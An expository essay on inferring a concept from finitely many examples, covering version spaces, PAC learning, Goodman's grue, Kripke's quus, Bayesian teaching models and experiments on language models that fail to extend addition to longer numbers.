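# Inferring an intended concept from finitely many examples, and whether a teacher can verify the match

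## The setting: a teacher, a learner and finitely many examples

Concept learning means forming a general rule from particular cases. A teacher has a rule in mind and shows a learner a few cases that fit it, and the learner infers a rule from them. Suppose the teacher means "multiples of 3" and shows the numbers 12, 18 and 30. The learner concludes "multiples of 6". That rule fits every number the teacher showed, but it is wrong because it excludes 9, which is a multiple of 3.

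The teacher's examples were correct but happened to be even numbers, so the learner's rule, "multiples of 6", fits them as well as the intended rule, "multiples of 3". Suppose the teacher now tests the learner on 24, 25 and 42. The learner answers yes, no, yes, all correct, because the two rules agree on every even number and on most odd ones. They differ only on odd multiples of 3 (3, 9, 15 and so on), and a teacher who has never thought of "multiples of 6" has no particular reason to try one.

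A teacher could simply say "multiples of 3", but often the teacher cannot convey a concept directly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on choosing examples for a learner, describes a geologist who knows exactly where the boundaries between igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic rock lie. She cannot convey those boundaries directly to her students, so she chooses rock samples to show them. The survey also mentions people who want a program to extract certain information from web pages. They may know exactly what to look for and be able to supply good examples, but be unable to write the rule in a form a machine could use.

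Developers of AI systems are in much the same position. They convey much of what they want through finite sets of examples, ratings and tests. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes through the main training methods. In one, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer; in another, the feedback is generated from a list of written principles. Either way, the model has to generalise from finite feedback to situations that training never contained. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, base their whole account of alignment on whether success on the requirements used in training extends to requirements the system has not encountered. In one of their examples, a model speeds up a piece of code, and the new code passes every test the user supplied but has a bug that shows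 only on an input nobody tried. This can happen without any deception by the model. In a similar failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a trained system in new situations competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

### The terms, on the example

A *concept* is a rule that sorts every possible case into "belongs" or "does not belong". The cases in the example are the positive whole numbers, but they could be anything. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), a paper on learners that ask questions, uses pairs of poker hands, with "the first hand beats the second" as the concept. Two differently worded rules are the same concept if they sort every case the same way, as "multiples of 3" and "numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 3" do.

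A concept usually covers far more data than anyone will ever see. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) call the set of all data a concept could produce its *efflux*. They distinguish it strictly from a dataset, which is the finite part that somebody has observed. The efflux of the teacher's concept is 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on without end, while the dataset is 12, 18, 30.

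The *hypothesis class* is the set of concepts the learner could end up with. For now, it contains all rules of the form "multiples of k", where k is a positive whole number (Achille and Soatto use the same family in an illustration of their own). This is a strong assumption about the learner. A learner with this class can never conclude "even numbers above 10" or "multiples of 3 below 1,000", although both rules fit 12, 18 and 30. A widely studied model of teaching also assumes that the teacher knows the class. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Teaching a black-box learner* that this is often untrue in real teaching.

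The teacher in the story gave *positive-only* examples, meaning only numbers that belong. *Labelled* examples come with a verdict, so the teacher can also show 10 and say that it does not belong. *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching* (2023), a paper on the theory of teaching by example, captures this difference in how it defines consistency between a concept and an observation. A concept is consistent with a bare number if it contains that number, and with a labelled number if it gives that number the same verdict. The difference matters even in this small case, because "multiples of 1", meaning all whole numbers, is consistent with every positive example the teacher could show, and only a negative example can rule it out.

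The *version space* is the set of concepts in the hypothesis class that agree with all the examples so far. The term goes back at least to Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which described a method for finding every rule that fits a set of positive and negative examples and applied it in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for interpreting chemical spectra. For multiples of k, you can find the version space by hand. The example "12 belongs" leaves only the values of k that divide 12, and "10 does not belong" rules out those that divide 10.

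| Examples so far | Values of k still possible |
|---|---|
| 12 belongs | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 |
| and 18 belongs | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| and 30 belongs | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| and 10 does not belong | 3, 6 |
| and 9 belongs | 3 |

The third example ruled out no further concepts, since every number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides 30. When the learner chose 6, three other concepts still fit the examples, including the teacher's.

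Sometimes the version space leaves only one kind of case in doubt. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, describes a program that has to learn which articles a user reads. Four yes-or-no features record whether each article is about crime, academic, local, or about music, and the program considers only rules that join features or their negations with "and". After five articles, the two remaining rules are "crime" and "crime and not local". These rules differ only on local articles about crime, so no number of other articles would help the program choose between them.

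A *match* means that the learner's concept gives the same answer as the teacher's on every possible case, seen or unseen. This is a much stronger condition than being right about the examples. *7.1 Learning Issues*, another part of the same textbook, describes two imaginary agents, N and P. N assumes that the positive examples it has seen are the only positives, and P assumes the same about the negatives. After learning that 12, 18 and 30 belong and 10 does not, both agents classify those four numbers correctly, but N rejects every other number, such as 9 or 300, while P accepts them all.

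### Three questions

"Has the learner got it?" can mean several things, and discussions of the subject often run them together:

1. Do the examples determine the concept?
2. Does the learner reach the concept?
3. Can the teacher know that the learner has reached it?

Whether the examples determine the concept depends only on the examples and the hypothesis class, not on the learner. In the class of multiples, the positive examples 12, 18 and 30 fit four concepts, so they do not determine "multiples of 3". Adding 9 as a positive example and 10 as a negative one leaves only that concept. If the class also includes "multiples of 3 below 1,000", the same five examples fit at least two concepts.

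Whether the learner reaches the concept depends on how the learner uses the examples. The learner in the story picks the narrowest rule that fits, "multiples of 6". Another learner, who spent last week on the three-times table, might hear 12, 18 and 30 and guess "multiples of 3", which is right although the examples did not rule out other concepts. A careless learner may forget that 9 was on the list and stay with "multiples of 6" even when the examples leave only one concept.

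Even when a learner has reached the intended concept, the teacher may be unable to verify it. Suppose the teacher tests the learner who jumped to "multiples of 3" on 9, 10 and 300, and all its answers are right. A learner whose rule is "multiples of 3 up to a million, and nothing above that" would give the same three answers. The teacher can ask about larger numbers, but any finite test has a largest number, and some rule with a cut-off above that number would also pass. So if the teacher has to allow for rules with a cut-off, and sees only the learner's answers, no finite test can rule them all out. Achille and Soatto call this the "teacher's conundrum".

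That argument depends on which rules the teacher has to allow for. If the teacher knows that the learner can only hold rules of the form "multiples of k", two examples can be enough to identify the learner's rule. A learner that accepts 3 and rejects 1 must hold "multiples of 3", because the only divisors of 3 are 1 and 3.

A learner can acquire the intended concept without yet knowing that it is the intended one. Mitchell (1997), in *lecture slides for textbook Machine Learning*, lists "Can't tell whether it has learned concept" among the complaints about a simple learning procedure called Find-S. Like the learner in the story, Find-S starts from the narrowest possible rule, widens it only as far as the positive examples require, and keeps no record of the other rules that would have fitted. It could therefore hold the right rule without any sign that the search is over. *A Mathematical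 Theory of Understanding* (2026) formally separates the concepts a learner has acquired from its beliefs about which concept the teacher intends.

The teacher knows the intended concept and has to find out which concept the learner holds, while the learner has to find out which concept the teacher intends. Someone has to compare the two concepts to confirm that they match.

### How close, and what the teacher can see

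A match is exact by definition, and many teachers would settle for less. Angluin defines both standards. A method *exactly identifies* the target if it always stops and names a concept identical to it; it has one guess, and the guess must be entirely right. The looser standard, which she takes from Leslie Valiant's work of 1984, is *probably approximately correct* identification. It assumes that cases turn up at random according to some probability distribution. The distance between two concepts is then the probability of drawing a case that belongs to one of them and not to the other:

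d(L, L′) = the sum of Pr(x) over all cases x that lie in exactly one of L and L′

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between its concept and the target is at most ε. The teacher will tolerate an error of up to ε, and δ is the allowed probability of failure, since a random sample of examples may be unrepresentative. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, a method must produce a concept that is wrong on at most 1 case in 100, in at least 95 of every 100 attempts.

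In the running example, the distance between the intended concept, "multiples of 3", and the learner's concept, "multiples of 6", depends heavily on how the numbers are drawn, even though neither concept changes. If every number from 1 to 600 is equally likely, the learner's error rate is one in six, because exactly 100 of the 600 are multiples of 3 but not of 6. Those 100 numbers are all odd and make up a third of the odd numbers. If 95 per cent of the draws are even and the rest are spread evenly over the odd numbers, the error rate drops to about 1.7 per cent. If all the draws are even, it drops to zero.

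This is why an error rate should always be stated with its distribution, and why a learner can make zero errors on the cases that usually turn up and still not match the target. Approximation can still be a reasonable aim. Zhu and colleagues treat exact and approximate teaching as two settings of the same problem, in which the teacher decides how far from the target the learner may end up, and someone who sorts rocks for a living may be content with 99 right out of 100. Approximation becomes a problem when the later cases differ from the earlier ones. *7.1 Learning Issues* makes a similar point about holding back some examples for a test, which only approximates how the learner will do on future tasks.

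The problem also depends on what the teacher can see. Suppose the learner is a short computer program. If the teacher opens the file and finds an instruction to divide by 6 and accept the number if there is no remainder, the teacher knows which concept the program uses. This requires no tests, and it tells the teacher how the program will classify every number, including those too large for anyone to try. A teacher who sees only the program's answers has to think of testing 9 or 15.

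Research on teaching covers both situations and some in between. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares a teacher who observes the learner's current hypothesis before choosing each new example with one who gets no feedback after the start. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher cannot fully observe the learner's model and gives the learner exams to estimate the model's current state.

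A teacher who knows how a learner learns can also work out what it has learned without looking inside it. If the teacher knows that the learner always takes the narrowest rule that fits, the teacher can predict "multiples of 6" from the examples alone. Zhu and colleagues call a learner a *clearbox* if the teacher knows its procedure completely, a *blackbox* if the teacher doesn't know it at all, and a *graybox* if the teacher knows part of it. The teacher may be able to learn more about a graybox's procedure by asking it for a prediction on a new case and working backwards from the answer.

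Looking inside the learner helps only to the extent that the teacher can read what is there. The program with its single division is easy to read. A neural network stores the concept in the values of many numerical weights, and no part of them need correspond to a line that mentions 6. Achille and Soatto go further and say that an outside agent typically has no access to a learner's encoding of a concept, and that the encoding would not be meaningful to share even with access.

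## Why finitely many examples fit many concepts

Five examples were enough to single out "multiples of 3" mainly because the learner considered only concepts of the form "multiples of k". If the learner could hold any concept at all, far more concepts would fit the same examples. When the set of possible objects is small, you can count them.

Take a world of ten cases, the numbers from 1 to 10. A concept gives each number a yes or a no, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 concepts. The teacher, who means "multiples of 3", labels the numbers 1 to 6: 3 and 6 belong, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 do not. Any concept that gets one of these six wrong drops out. Every way of labelling 7, 8, 9 and 10 remains, and there are 2^4 = 16 of those. In general, with n cases of which the teacher has labelled m:

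number of concepts left = 2^(n − m)

One of the 16 concepts is "multiples of 3", which accepts 9 and rejects 7, 8 and 10. Another accepts nothing above 6, and a third accepts 7, 8 and 10 but not 9.

Of the 16 concepts that fit the teacher's labels, 8 include 9 and 8 exclude it, because the concepts can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on 9. The same holds for 7, 8 and 10, the other unlabelled numbers. The labels alone therefore give no information about whether any of these four numbers belongs.

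More examples don't break the tie between concepts that include an unlabelled number and concepts that exclude it. If the teacher now labels the number 9, eight concepts remain, and each of the unlabelled numbers 7, 8 and 10 belongs to exactly four of them. The tie persists until the teacher has labelled all ten numbers, which leaves the learner nothing to predict. If the cases are instead all the positive whole numbers, the teacher can never label them all, and infinitely many concepts fit any finite set of examples.

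### The need for a bias

A learner that treats all the concepts that fit its examples alike can only repeat the labels it has seen. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) used this result to argue against the idea that a good learning program should be free of bias. By "bias" he meant any basis, other than agreement with the examples, for preferring one generalisation to another. Since a program without bias cannot generalise, he thought researchers should study which biases to build in and state them openly.

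Having a bias is not enough, as Poole and Mackworth's agents N and P show. N rejects every case it has not seen, and P accepts every such case. Both guesses are among the 16 survivors. Most people would call "multiples of 3" a better guess than either, but *Learning Issues* points out that this judgement has to come from outside the data. Whether a bias is good is then an empirical question of whether it works.

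Treating all 16 concepts as equally probable assumes that someone labeled each number by a separate fair coin toss, so that the labels of 3 and 6 give no information about the label of 9. This is a strong assumption, and it is false for most teachers, so equal probabilities are not a neutral starting point.

It is also the assumption behind the best-known "no free lunch" theorem about learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a learner's score is how many of the four open numbers it gets right, averaged over the 16 concepts the teacher might have in mind. N excludes all four numbers, so it gets four right for 1 of the concepts, three for 4, two for 6, one for 4 and none for 1, an average of two. P and a learner that guesses "multiples of 3" also average two. Wolpert proved more generally that any two learning methods have the same expected error on cases outside the training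 set when that error is averaged evenly over all possible targets.

The theorem rules out a proof that one learning method beats another on unseen cases whatever the target may be. It does not show that no method is better than any other in practice, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. The even average gives most of its weight to targets without any pattern. There are 2^1,000 concepts over the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the full list of a thousand answers. Teachers rarely have such concepts in mind. If the ones they do have in mind are more often like "multiples of 3" than like "3, 6, 7 and 10", a learner that prefers regular concepts will do better than N or P.

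### Grue

Preferring regular concepts helps only if we can say which concepts are regular. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard this is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Suppose every emerald examined before some time t was green. We expect the next one to be green too. Goodman introduced the word "grue", which applies to things examined before t if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If we expect that pattern to continue, an emerald first examined after t should be grue, which means blue. So the same evidence and the same kind of reasoning lead to two incompatible predictions.

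Whether a concept looks simple depends partly on the words one starts with, and a teacher cannot assume that the learner starts with the same ones. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" has a date hidden in it and "green" does not. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for blue things examined before t and green things not examined before t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in it.

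Goodman asked which past regularities we may *project*, that is, extend to new cases. Hume had explained our predictions as habits that past regularities produce in us, and Goodman objected that only some regularities produce such habits. His example was his own lecture. Every word his audience had heard so far came before the lecture's final sentence, but nobody concluded that every later word would too. He proposed that we may project words with a long record of use in earlier predictions, such as "green" but not "grue". In Mitchell's terms, this is a bias that speakers inherit with their language. It explains our preference for "green" well enough, but a learner without that history would have no reason to share that preference.

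### Quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a puzzle that resembles Goodman's but concerns something else. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so some such limit always exists.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

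x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and you are now asked for 68 + 57. Your past sums fit addition, but they fit Kripke's function "quus" equally well, since quus gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic claims that you may have meant quus by "plus" all along, in which case you should answer 5 to go on using the word as you did before.

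Kripke grants that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and he asks what that fact is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) emphasises that the sceptic grants you perfect memory and lets you cite anything about your mind or past behaviour. The puzzle is therefore usually read as being about whether such a fact exists, although Hannah Ginsborg defends a reading on which it is about knowledge. Goodman takes the meanings of "green" and "grue" for granted and asks which of them we may project, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks whether any fact fixes which rule a person meant.

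The sceptic can also challenge the claim that you learned a general method rather than a list of answers. For example, you might add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the sceptic's response that by "count" you may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting in every case you have met but differs in some you haven't. If you explain "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that rule in the same way.

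David Lewis defended the naive answer that addition is the more natural thing to intend, because adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding means doing something different. This is close to saying that people have an inductive bias that settles what they mean. Paul Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people don't seem to work out what they mean by "plus" by comparing how natural the candidates are.

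### Dispositions and shared practice

A popular reply to the sceptic appeals to a person's *dispositions*, which cover how they would answer as well as how they have answered so far. Even before anyone asked you for 68 + 57, you were disposed to answer 125, so you meant addition. This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it.

But the sceptic can move the threshold. Some numbers are so long that you could not take them in during your lifetime, and you have no disposition to add them. Suppose "skaddition" agrees with addition on all the numbers you could manage and gives 5 for the rest. Your dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there intact, and that a person might similarly be disposed to add enormous numbers. Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same sort of object on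 Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. The behaviour of such a being would tell us little about an actual person's dispositions.

Mistakes cause another difficulty. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposes to count only the answers that people stably give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who means some quus-like function and regularly gets it wrong could give the same answers in the same conditions. Ruling this out seems to require assuming that the speaker means addition, which is what the dispositions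 were supposed to establish. Kripke's main objection was that a disposition describes what you *will* answer, while what you mean determines what you *should* answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves this kind of "should".

On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke develops a reply that appeals to shared practice instead of seeking a fact about the individual. We may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours in enough cases, and other people correct him when they don't. This is useful because we rely on such agreement all the time, as when we ask a grocer for five red apples and expect to get five.

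Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are as finite as a person's. Everyone in it could agree on every sum that any of them will ever do, and their answers would still fit skaddition. If it is a problem that whatever seems right to a person on a desert island is right, a community seems to have the same problem. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker questioned whether a practice needs several people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their view is that a practice requires regular action on many occasions, which one person can supply.

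Agreement with a community is still good evidence in daily life, because people resemble one another and have usually had similar training. A teacher assessing a different kind of learner can rely less on these similarities.

### What carries over to a program

Suppose now that the learner is a frozen program, meaning that nothing in it changes any more and that the same input always leads to the same output. People can argue about whether the program *means* addition by the plus sign. There is no such room for argument about what it outputs for 68 + 57, or for any other input it can take. It computes a definite function, and on each case either agrees with the teacher's concept or does not. (If the program picks its answers partly at random, it has definite probabilities instead.)

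Kripke considered machines as a way to answer the sceptic. He objected that real machines are finite and break down, and that we need to know what the designer intended before we can say which outputs are breakdowns. This objection matters to someone who wants to use a machine to settle what a person meant, but much less to a teacher who only wants to know whether the program's answers will agree with the intended rule.

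The teacher's problem is therefore one of knowledge, because a teacher who has seen only a handful of answers lacks most of the facts. Kripke's sceptic asks whether even all the facts would settle what someone means, and solving that puzzle would not supply the missing ones. If a philosopher proved that to mean addition is to be in a certain mental state, a teacher who had seen a pupil get twenty sums right would still not know whether the pupil was in that state.

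A problem closer to Kripke's puzzle remains on the teacher's side. A match requires the teacher's concept to either include or exclude each possible case. "Multiples of 3" does this even for a thousand-digit number that nobody has ever thought about, because the rule determines the answer. Many everyday concepts don't. For example, a program may be trying to learn the reading habits of a user who reads articles about crime. The user may never have considered whether a review of a crime novel counts, and may have no view until the program asks. If the user then says yes, it isn't clear whether they are reporting a view they already had or forming a new one.

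George Wilson, whose view is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". His critics reply that this makes correctness too subjective, or that the sceptic's challenge applies to his account as well. One can accept that some concepts leave cases undecided without settling that dispute. In a case that the teacher's concept leaves undecided, the learner's answer neither agrees nor disagrees with it. A teacher who dislikes the answer may be finding out what they want rather than detecting a misunderstanding.

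### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. They treat a model's training data as its finite history of use. Success on those data, or on any finite set of new and harder cases, does not by itself show that the model has acquired the rule. They don't think the reply from shared practice helps much here, because other people continually correct a speaker, while a benchmark test compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements.

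They then tested addition, where longer numbers make the problem bigger without changing the rule. They trained six language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a certain length, and tested them on longer ones. An answer counted only if every digit was right. Under ordinary training, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M got only 30 and 36 per cent of sums right, even at the trained lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct sums for the other four.

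| Model and training | Longest trained numbers | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, ordinary | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, extra number features | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, extra number features | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
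| Qwen3-0.6B, column markers | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, extra number features | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

With "extra number features", the model receives numerical information about each number alongside its digits and is trained to represent things such as carries. The "column markers" indicate which digits are in the same column, but not how to add or carry.

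With ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B behaves rather like a quadder whose threshold is 15 digits instead of the number 57. A teacher who tested it only on shorter numbers would see 94 per cent correct and have no warning that it fails on longer ones. Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts this collapse, which seems too strong. Kripke's argument applies equally to people and to a learner that adds numbers of every length correctly, so it cannot predict which learners will fail. It does show that the training sums are compatible with different answers to the longer ones. How a model extends the rule depends on its biases. The column markers are good evidence of this, since they changed how Qwen3-0.6B extended the rule and raised its accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34 per cent.

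The collapse could mean that these models learned a wrong rule, or that they learned addition but could not carry it out reliably on long numbers. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test mixes two things, because a longer sum requires the model both to represent longer numbers and to apply the procedure to them. They examined Llama-3.2-1B with a probe, a simple statistical model used to predict a given piece of information from a network's internal state. After the model's ordinary training, the probe identified the last digit of the sum only 12.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 10. The extra number features raised this to 84.8 per cent, yet the model's accuracy on longer numbers still collapsed. Better numerical information inside the model was therefore not enough to prevent the collapse, although this doesn't show that the model represented long numbers properly.

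In a different experiment, larger models received the rule for addition in the prompt. They had to add the last digit of each number and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the digits they had used, and repeat, recording every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 to 0.

The recorded steps suggest that even the correct sums mostly did not come from the rule in the prompt. For 55900 + 40560, Qwen3-32B wrote 0 for every digit of the result. Its final recorded step would have given 100000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96460. Over all the lengths tested, its recorded steps led to the right answer for only 28 of its 594 correct sums. Barman and colleagues report in the main text that 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a fully correct record, but in an appendix they report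 that none did. They also cite work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than one general algorithm.

These results come from small models, or from larger ones with extended reasoning switched off, and none could use a calculator. Barman and colleagues expect that tools or closer supervision of the steps might extend the range. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the strongest current systems add.

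A model fails to match the teacher if it has the wrong rule or if it applies the right one badly, because either way its answers differ from the teacher's on some sums. The distinction matters for predicting or repairing the errors, but correct and incorrect answers alone may not reveal it, just as 28 for 19 + 19 could be Smith's slip in adding or her correct answer under another rule. The kind of error can help distinguish the two. For example, if the model dropped fewer carries when it worked in smaller steps, that would point to poor execution. Column markers improved Qwen3-0.6B's results, which suggests that lining up the digits was part of its trouble. But that improvement came from training the model differently, so it does not show that the model with ordinary training had learned addition and merely failed to apply it.

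## What makes a learner choose one concept over the others

If a learner reasons with probabilities, Bayes' rule shows where its inductive bias, the preference among concepts that fit the examples equally well, comes in:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every concept in the hypothesis class)

Here X stands for the examples and h for one of the concepts. P(h) is the *prior*, how probable the learner thought h was before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, how probable the examples would be if the teacher had h in mind. The result is the *posterior*, how probable the learner thinks h is after seeing the examples. So a learner can favour a concept because it seemed plausible from the start, or because the examples would be a strange coincidence if the teacher had a different concept in mind.

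### The size principle

If the teacher draws examples at random from a concept with s members, each example has probability 1/s, and a series of n examples has probability 1/sⁿ. Smaller concepts therefore make the same examples more probable, and their advantage grows with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*.

We can apply it to the teacher who showed 12, 18 and 30. The cases are the numbers from 1 to 100, and the learner initially gives every concept the same prior. The only concepts that fit the examples are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and of 6.

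| Concept | Size | Probability of drawing 12, 18, 30 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 6 | 16 | 1 in 4,096 | 86.9% |
| Multiples of 3 | 33 | 1 in 35,937 | 9.9% |
| Multiples of 2 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | 2.8% |
| Multiples of 1 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

The learner is about 87 per cent sure of "multiples of 6", which is wrong, although its reasoning is sound. When a teacher who means "multiples of 3" draws three numbers at random, all three are even only about 11 per cent of the time, and the learner cannot tell that this has happened. A fourth example could correct the error. If it is 9, it rules out "multiples of 6" and "multiples of 2", and the posterior for "multiples of 3" rises to 98.8 per cent.

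The learner's choice also depends on the prior. A learner who spent last week on the three-times table might think "multiples of 3" nine times as probable as "multiples of 6" before the lesson. That prior is just strong enough to keep "multiples of 3" ahead after the examples 12, 18 and 30.

The choice also depends on how the learner thinks the examples were picked. If the teacher picks numbers at random from the whole range and then says whether each one belongs, 12, 18 and 30 are equally probable under all four concepts, and each concept stays at 25 per cent. If the teacher always picks even numbers out of habit, a learner who knows this gives "multiples of 3" and "multiples of 6" the same posterior, about 48 per cent each. A learner who doesn't know it will mistake the even numbers for evidence that the concept contains only even numbers.

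Tenenbaum tested whether people generalise in this way. He showed eight people one or more numbers that a simple computer program accepted and asked them how probable it was that the program would accept each of 30 others. After a single example, such as 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that seemed close to it in some way (they rated 8 above 9, and 17 above 87). After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no obvious rule, the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

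A Bayesian model that combined the size principle with a prior over 5,083 possible concepts accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A model without the size principle accounted for 74 per cent, and one that always chose the narrowest concept in the class accounted for 47 per cent.

The learner's choice depends heavily on the prior. The concept "powers of two from 2 to 64, except 4 and 32" contains exactly the four numbers that people saw, and the size principle alone makes it about five times as probable as "powers of two". Nobody in the experiment seems to have considered it. Without a prior against such concepts, a learner who follows the size principle always chooses the bare list of examples, as Poole and Mackworth's agent N does.

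### Examples chosen to help

Few teachers choose their examples at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares teaching "even numbers" by showing 2, 2 and 2 with teaching it by showing 2, 18 and 202. Both series are equally probable if someone draws at random from a fixed set of even numbers and puts each one back. But a beginner who sees only 2s will probably conclude that the concept is the number 2.

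Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher and a learner who each take the other into account:

P(teacher shows d | h) is proportional to P(learner infers h | d)^α

P(learner infers h | d) is proportional to P(teacher shows d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples d that would lead the learner to the right concept, and α sets how strongly (Shafto and colleagues use α = 1). The learner asks which concept would have led a helpful teacher to choose these examples. Each formula depends on the other's result, so you start from random sampling and alternate between them until the results stop changing.

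One round of this changes the running example. A helpful teacher who means "multiples of 3" will show three even numbers only about 1.3 times in 100, compared with 11 times in 100 if she draws at random. If she shows 9, 12 and 30, the learner's confidence in "multiples of 3" rises from 96.5 per cent to 99.9. But if she shows 12, 18 and 30, its confidence in "multiples of 6" rises from 87 per cent to 98.6, because a helpful teacher who meant "multiples of 3" would almost certainly have included an odd number. The teacher in the example meant to help, but she hadn't thought of "multiples of 6" and didn't know that she needed an odd number, so a learner who trusts her more becomes more confident of the wrong concept.

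People make inferences of this kind. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game in which the concept was a rectangle on a board and the examples were points inside or outside it. Students acting as teachers put their positive examples mostly in the corners and 97 per cent of their negative ones close to the edge (both measured per unit of area). Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points, which the experimenters had actually generated, drew rectangles with the positive examples in the corners. Learners who had picked the points themselves did not tend to do this.

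Something similar may happen in infancy. Shafto and colleagues discuss an experiment by József Topál and others in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in full view, hid it under another. Ten-month-old infants often kept searching under the first container. They did so significantly less when the adult left out the usual signals of teaching (calling their name and looking back and forth between them and the container). One reading is that the signals led the infants to take a few hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

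To be helpful, a teacher needs to know which wrong concepts the learner is likely to form. In one case in *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024), the intended concept is "greater than 2", but the simulated learner believes it is "greater than 4". Only the numbers 3 and 4 can reveal the mistake. The language model GPT-4, acting as the teacher, tended to show such numbers early when the type of learner was known. When the type was unknown, it still showed them earlier than random choice would have.

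### How far people share concepts

Tenenbaum's eight subjects generalised in similar ways, and a teacher whose learner has the same biases can teach a concept with few examples. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested to what extent people who use the same words have the same concepts, and to what extent they believe they do.

The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person had one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and each time the person also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that allows for inconsistent answers and is biased toward fewer groups.

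People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing. Yet with about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 different versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same version ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether features such as "smart" applied to each animal or politician, and their answers showed similar numbers of versions.

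Most people did not expect this. They typically thought about two thirds of the others would agree with them, whether the true share was 80 per cent or close to zero. Their estimates clearly rose only on questions where nearly everyone agreed.

Marti and colleagues report a figure for agreement between people that is hard to interpret. It averages 50 per cent, with a range from 33 to 62, and they take it to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a question has two possible answers, two random people must agree at least half the time on average, so the 33 per cent can't be a simple rate of agreement. The evidence that each concept has several versions comes from the grouping, not from this figure.

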